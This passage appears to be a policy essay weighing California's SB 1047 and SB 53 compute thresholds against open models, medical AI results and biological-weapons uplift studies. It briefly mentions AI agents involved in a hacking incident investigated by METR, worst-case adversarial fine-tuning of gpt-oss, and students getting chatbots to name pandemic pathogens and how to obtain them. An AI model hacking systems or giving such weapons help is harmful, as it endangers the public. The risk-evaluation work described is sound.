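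Neither model tests what critics predicted, because both are too small. OpenAI said that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At a rated speed of about 10^15 operations per second, that is:

2.1 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 operations

Chips never run at their rated speed for months, so the true figure must be lower, and the model used less than 8 percent of the threshold. Gemma 4's largest version has 31 billion parameters, and by the usual approximation Google would have needed to train it on more than 500 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. The opponents' prediction was about open models above that threshold.

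Open models also got much closer to the frontier without reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations. The Assembly committee's 2025 analysis listed R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone can download, beside OpenAI's o3 as an example of a frontier model. R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the threshold. The think tanks' forecast of a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier assumed that such models would soon need more than 10^26 operations, but R1 did not.

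OpenAI's release also bears on whether a developer can vouch for everything others might do to its model, which the Assembly committee's staff had doubted in 2024. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how, before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible by fine-tuning it for biology and hacking. The altered model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its own danger level, and it added at most a little to what other open models could do in biology.

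This was close to what SB 1047 would have required of a much larger model, and the company went ahead with the release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had postponed the release in July to allow more safety tests, and the model came out about three weeks later than planned. That delay was a small loss for researchers, but OpenAI's test results were reassuring and it did not have to convince a court of anything. A harmless model with inconclusive tests would have been a harder case for SB 1047.

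A company can also lose enthusiasm for open models without such a law, as Meta did. In July 2025, after SB 1047 was vetoed and before SB 53 passed, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", citing safety as a reason. If SB 1047 had been in force, its opponents would very likely have blamed it for that statement.

SB 53's influence is hard to measure for the same reason. A company that decides not to publish a model need not tell anyone, and if it does, it may have had several reasons for the decision. Meta's public explanation of its decision in Europe was unusual. SB 53 gives companies little legal reason to hold a model back, so a steady supply of open models under it would not prove that SB 1047 would have been harmless.

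### The threshold in 2026

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the same day that these included models that had advanced the frontier, and that some had used considerably less compute. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

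A LessWrong forum user noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that the figure includes the training that follows a model's initial run. Another user pointed out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models exceeding the limit. Other companies keep their figures secret, so their models may be bigger.

This supports the sponsors' claim that SB 1047 was narrow, and the bill was even narrower than they said. In 2024 both sides expected the best models to pass 10^26 operations soon, and Grok-3 did. But two years after the veto, most of Anthropic's models were still below the threshold, so SB 1047 would not have covered them. If the bill left out so many frontier models, it could hardly have deprived many researchers of them.

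It counts equally against SB 1047 as a safety law, and it bears out Heim and Koessler's warning about better algorithms. McCandlish gave an example from current law, saying that reliance on the 10^26 threshold alone had kept the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. He was apparently referring to what METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, calls "the OpenAI / Hugging Face hacking incident". METR investigated the behaviour of AI agents in that incident.

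Better algorithms let companies build stronger models with less computing, which takes models out of the scope of a law like SB 1047. Midha and other critics who expected them to bring many more models under the bill were mostly wrong about the direction of the effect.

Legislators can respond by lowering the limit, and Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that it be 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish said this would probably affect Anthropic more than most, since he believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. The European Union's AI Act already uses 10^25 as its default limit for identifying models that pose a systemic risk.

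A lower limit would make some of the warnings from 2024 more realistic. Llama 3.1 405B, which SB 1047 would not have covered, would be above a limit of 10^25. A training run at that limit cost about $10 million at the 2024 price, which a rich university could afford. The largest biology models in Epoch AI's survey would still be below the limit, but by a factor of ten instead of a hundred. How much this matters depends on the duties attached to the limit, and SB 53's duties are light.

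These duties may become stricter. In November 2026, Newsom's office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A law with a lower threshold and stricter duties would require a new assessment of its effect on open models, because the reassuring calculations for SB 1047 would no longer apply.

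California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change SB 53's definitions, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department must take advice from academics and the open-source community, among others. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* says the department should prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will apply. Those criteria favour a compute threshold. A definition based on what a model can do would catch small, dangerous models, but a developer can only apply it with confidence once the model exists. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition puts unnecessary rules on relatively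 harmless models.

### Two medical results from general models

In 2024, opponents of the bill could not cite any medical advance that depended on a large general model, but a few early examples existed by the end of 2025.

One came from Gemma 2, an open general language model with 27 billion parameters, which researchers at Google and Yale trained further on data about which genes are active in individual cells. Rizvi and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting system, C2S-Scale, in *Scaling Large Language Models for Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis*. The team wanted a drug that would make tumours more visible to the immune system, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. They had the model simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs, and it picked out silmitasertib, which doctors had already tested against some cancers for other reasons.

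The researchers then tested silmitasertib on human cells of a type absent from the training data. The drug alone had no useful effect, but with a low dose of interferon, an immune signalling protein, it increased antigen presentation by about half. In antigen presentation, cells display fragments of their proteins for immune cells to inspect.

The critics should have been talking about projects like this in 2024. This one started from a large general model that a company had published, and Google said smaller versions of the system could not make the prediction. The critics were therefore right that an older or smaller model is not always an adequate substitute, though they had assumed it without evidence.

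But SB 1047 would not have covered the model. Google trained Gemma 2 on 13 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × (27 × 10^9) × (13 × 10^12), or 2.1 × 10^24, operations. That is 2 percent of the bill's threshold and about a fifth of the one Anthropic now recommends. The result also comes from an experiment on cells in a dish. Patients would have to wait for clinical trials, and most cancer trials fail.

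The other result used a closed model, Google's Gemini 2.0. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several copies of the model propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. The researchers asked it for existing compounds that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. One of its suggestions, KIRA6, slowed the growth of three leukaemia cell lines in the laboratory, though this too is a long way from a treatment.

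Google has not published how much computing it used to train Gemini 2.0, so it is unclear whether the total exceeded 10^26 operations. If it did, Google would have had duties under SB 1047 but could still have sold access to the model, and the leukaemia researchers did not need its parameters. Their work could have suffered if Google had responded by making the model refuse more questions about biology, but companies have been adding such filters without SB 1047. Anthropic introduced one in May 2025 for dangerous questions about biological and other weapons.

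Wiener's office also cited medicine in support of SB 53, writing in 2025 that AI was "accelerating drug discovery and medical diagnostics", but it gave no example either.

### Biological weapons

The harm that SB 1047 was meant to prevent is as hard to observe as a lost cure, but researchers have now tested part of it. In an earlier classroom exercise at MIT, students got chatbots to name four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour and explain how to obtain them. This showed that students could get such information, but making a virus also takes skill with living cells and laboratory equipment.

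Hong and colleagues (2026) tested those skills in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet, and gave both laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

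Only four or five people in each group finished, so the trial could have missed a considerable effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent in the other group. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 may therefore have helped a little or not at all. Either result would fit the NTIA's conclusion about the models of 2024 better than Sunny Gandhi's claim that AI had already given practical help with biological weapons.

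The trial cannot settle the matter for newer models. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the company's threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons. This is the company's own judgement and may be a precaution. No one has published a trial of novices using Opus 5.5 that is comparable to the 2025 one. Still, Anthropic knows the model better than outsiders do, and a stricter classification means extra work for the company and restrictions on its product.

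Anthropic has not said whether training Opus 5.5 took more than 10^26 operations. The LessWrong user who thought the largest Claude models might exceed the limit guessed that it probably did. If it did not, SB 1047 would have placed no duties on the kind of model the bill's author was worried about.
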